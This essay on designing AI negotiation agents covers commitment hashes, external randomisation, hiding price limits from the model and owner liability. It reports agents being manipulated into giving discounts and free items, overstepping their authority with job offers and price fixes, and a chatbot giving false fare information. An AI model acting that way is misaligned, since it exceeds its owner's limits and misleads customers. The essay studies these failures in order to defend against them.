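AI agents can already use commit-and-reveal. In *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), forecasting agents post a hash of their predictions on a blockchain before a deadline and reveal the predictions afterwards, and a program on the blockchain checks that they match the hash. The published hash formula includes the round, the predictions and a 32-byte secret, but not the agent's identity, so on its own it would not stop one agent from copying another's forecast.

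Albayaydh and Zhao propose a similar format for auctions between agents, in which the bid message contains both the bid and the hash. The hash prevents a bidder from changing its bid later, but the auctioneer sees the bid at once and could pass it on. Their trials with two small Llama models did not isolate the effect of the hash, so they did not measure how much it protects a bidder.

Cryptographic commitments suit a definite move such as a price. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that it is unclear how to apply them to agents that talk freely. An agent can send a secure hash of its bid and then mention the bid in its next message.

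### Drawing random moves outside the model

An agent that needs a mixed strategy can state the odds and let an ordinary program pick the move at those odds. Foster tested most of this arrangement by giving six models a random number tool and telling them what odds to follow. Their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0. Three of the models should each have chosen the less likely option 666 times in 3,840 decisions, and they chose it 663, 667 and 667 times.

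The tool helped less reliably in the matching pennies game, where the models had to work out the odds themselves. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna came close to equilibrium play with it, but Gemma 4's average error was still 19 points. Foster advises prescribing the odds wherever somebody knows them and also supplying the tool. In a stricter version, the program would carry out the drawn move directly, so the model could not override it.

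The drawback is that somebody has to find the right odds, which is easy for the two warehouses but hard for a game that nobody has solved. Where the model still chooses the odds, Foster suggests checking before deployment how often it picks each move, though this can only reveal a habit, not remove it.

### Keeping limits away from the negotiator

Telling agents to keep a secret reduced leaks only modestly in the experiments described earlier. Leaving the secret out of the prompt is safer, because an agent can't reveal a number it never received. A separate program can hold the price limit and send the negotiating model only an instruction to accept, refuse or name a new price.

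*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed code to set all of its simulated suppliers' prices and to make every decision to accept or walk away. A language model only puts the result into words. If the model states the wrong price when it accepts, the software refuses the deal. Fan and colleagues chose this design because a supplier played entirely by a language model stays "persuadable", and a buyer could talk it into selling below its minimum price.

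The benchmark did not include a version of the same market with suppliers played entirely by models, so it doesn't show how much the separation saves. It does show that a buyer with a firm limit still needs to bargain well. One product had a market price of ¥199.75, an opening quote of ¥149.81 and a hidden lowest price of ¥101.27. A buyer who accepted the opening quote would capture 51% of the range between the market price and the lowest price. Claude Opus 4.7 captured an average of 81% across its deals with honest suppliers.

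Hiding agents' price limits can benefit both sides. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model traded in auctions with three buyers and three sellers. In one condition, the agents knew only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. In another, they knew the exact values and costs. Agents with the exact figures demanded more and trades fell through, so Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 64% of the possible gains instead of 95%, and Grok 4.7 agents 62% instead of 97%.

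Exact figures helped one model and hurt another in two-player bargaining, where the researchers scored each outcome from 0 for no deal to 1 for an even split. When players knew both sides' price limits, instead of only whether a profitable price existed, GPT-6 Sol's score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 and Grok 4.7's fell from 0.71 to 0.17. Both sides received the extra information, so these results don't measure what an agent loses when its opponent learns its limit but it doesn't learn the opponent's.

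An agent's offers can also reveal its limit. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, gives the example of a buyer with a $3,000 budget who offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The shrinking steps point to the budget although nobody has mentioned it. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, three prediction programs estimated the budget closely 82% to 83% of the time. Rani then added random noise to the offers, with more noise early on, and the rate fell to between 33% and 40%. Deals also fell from 97% to 90% of negotiations, and talks took about 1.4 times as long.

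These negotiators followed a formula and were not language models. The formula also made the leak unusually severe, because it raised the offers steadily until the last one equalled the budget. A buyer could reduce the leak without adding noise by making its offers approach a target price that doesn't depend on its budget. The prediction programs had learned only from offers without noise, which makes the defence look more effective than it is.

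### Waiting for other offers

Shopping agents tend to take the first proposal, so the owner may want a program to decide when the agent can accept. Suppose prices are equally likely to fall anywhere from $8 to $12, new sellers keep arriving, and waiting for each one costs the customer $0.25 in time. The customer should accept the first price of about $9.41 or less. Below that price, waiting for one more offer costs more than it is expected to save. The program could hide higher offers from the model so that it can't accept them.

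Nobody appears to have tested this on agents. The closest evidence comes from the trained seller in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*. In one published negotiation, two of the three buyers stuck to their opening bids, and the seller spent its remaining messages on the third, who raised its bid and had the largest budget. All buyers in that market had to open at about 25% to 30% of the list price, so the seller could learn almost nothing from their first bids and had to wait for later ones.

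Waiting can also expose fraud. Of the 576 suppliers in E-Commerce Bench, 152 were fraudulent, and they conceded more slowly than even the toughest honest ones. A buyer that accepts early never sees this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money of the 18 models tested but sent 18.5% of its order spending to fraudulent suppliers, compared with 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7.

### Testing the actual pairing

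Shi and colleagues recommend testing how models interact before deployment, because payoff gaps in their mixed groups lasted all ten rounds. Results for a related model are not a reliable substitute for this testing. When Erdogan and colleagues told trading agents each other's exact values instead of only a ranking, total gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum for GPT-6 Sol but rose from 69% to 79% for GPT-6 Luna.

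A useful test gives the agent the same prompt, tools and information it will have in use, and swaps the roles. It should include scripted opponents that try to exploit the agent, since a copy of the same model may never attempt the trick that works. If a trick succeeds in only 1% of conversations, a tester needs about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The owner also has to repeat the test when either model changes, but often won't know which model the opponent uses.

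### Promises that the owner may have to keep

People already act on deals that agents make. In Project Deal, Anthropic staff handed over the belongings that their Claude agents had traded. An agent's owner may also have to pay for what the agent says, even when nobody intended the agent to make a deal.

The standard example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to the actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund.

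Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 with interest and fees.

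The ruling is narrower than people sometimes assume. It rests on negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline carelessly gave false information and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, and courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's rulings. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

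Air Canada's chatbot made its mistake without any pressure, but customers can also talk an agent into bad promises. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month in 2025. Anthropic employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were getting the staff discount, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

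Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a chief executive agent whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It was a poor check because it ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses.

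The agents also nearly made promises they had no power to make. Both were ready to fix a price of $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds of onions in a January purchase, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper had no authority to hire anyone, but it offered another employee a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures. The shopkeeper had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and its inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item. It could collect payment before ordering, but a person had to make each purchase because it had no access to a payment system. These changes were introduced alongside new models and prompts, and the staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so the trial can't show how much each measure helped. Reporters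 at the *Wall Street Journal*, who later tested both versions of the shop, still found ways to get free items.

The safest limit on an agent's authority is a check outside the model. The owner can list what the agent may offer, such as a lowest price, a largest discount and a few standard contract terms, and have a program block anything else or send it to a person. Albayaydh and Zhao tested a program that checked agents' messages against the rules of a negotiation. With the program, outcomes varied less for both Llama models, but average efficiency barely changed, going from 76% to 78% for one model and from 84% to 83% for the other. The program enforced the format of offers, not an owner's budget, so these results support this kind of limit only indirectly.

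The check has to cover ordinary sentences as well as formal offers. In E-Commerce Bench, one program scans the agent's messages for signs that it has agreed to join a supplier's membership scheme, and charges the fee if it finds them. The check must also run before the message is sent, because after Moffatt, a company can't count on an internal rule, or a correct web page elsewhere, to cancel what its chatbot has told a customer.

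Tight limits will make an agent miss some good deals and require people to review exceptions, but they can also strengthen the agent's bargaining position. An agent that visibly cannot lower a posted price has the advantage that Schelling described in a negotiator with fixed instructions. The owner should publish the price and keep the lowest acceptable price private.
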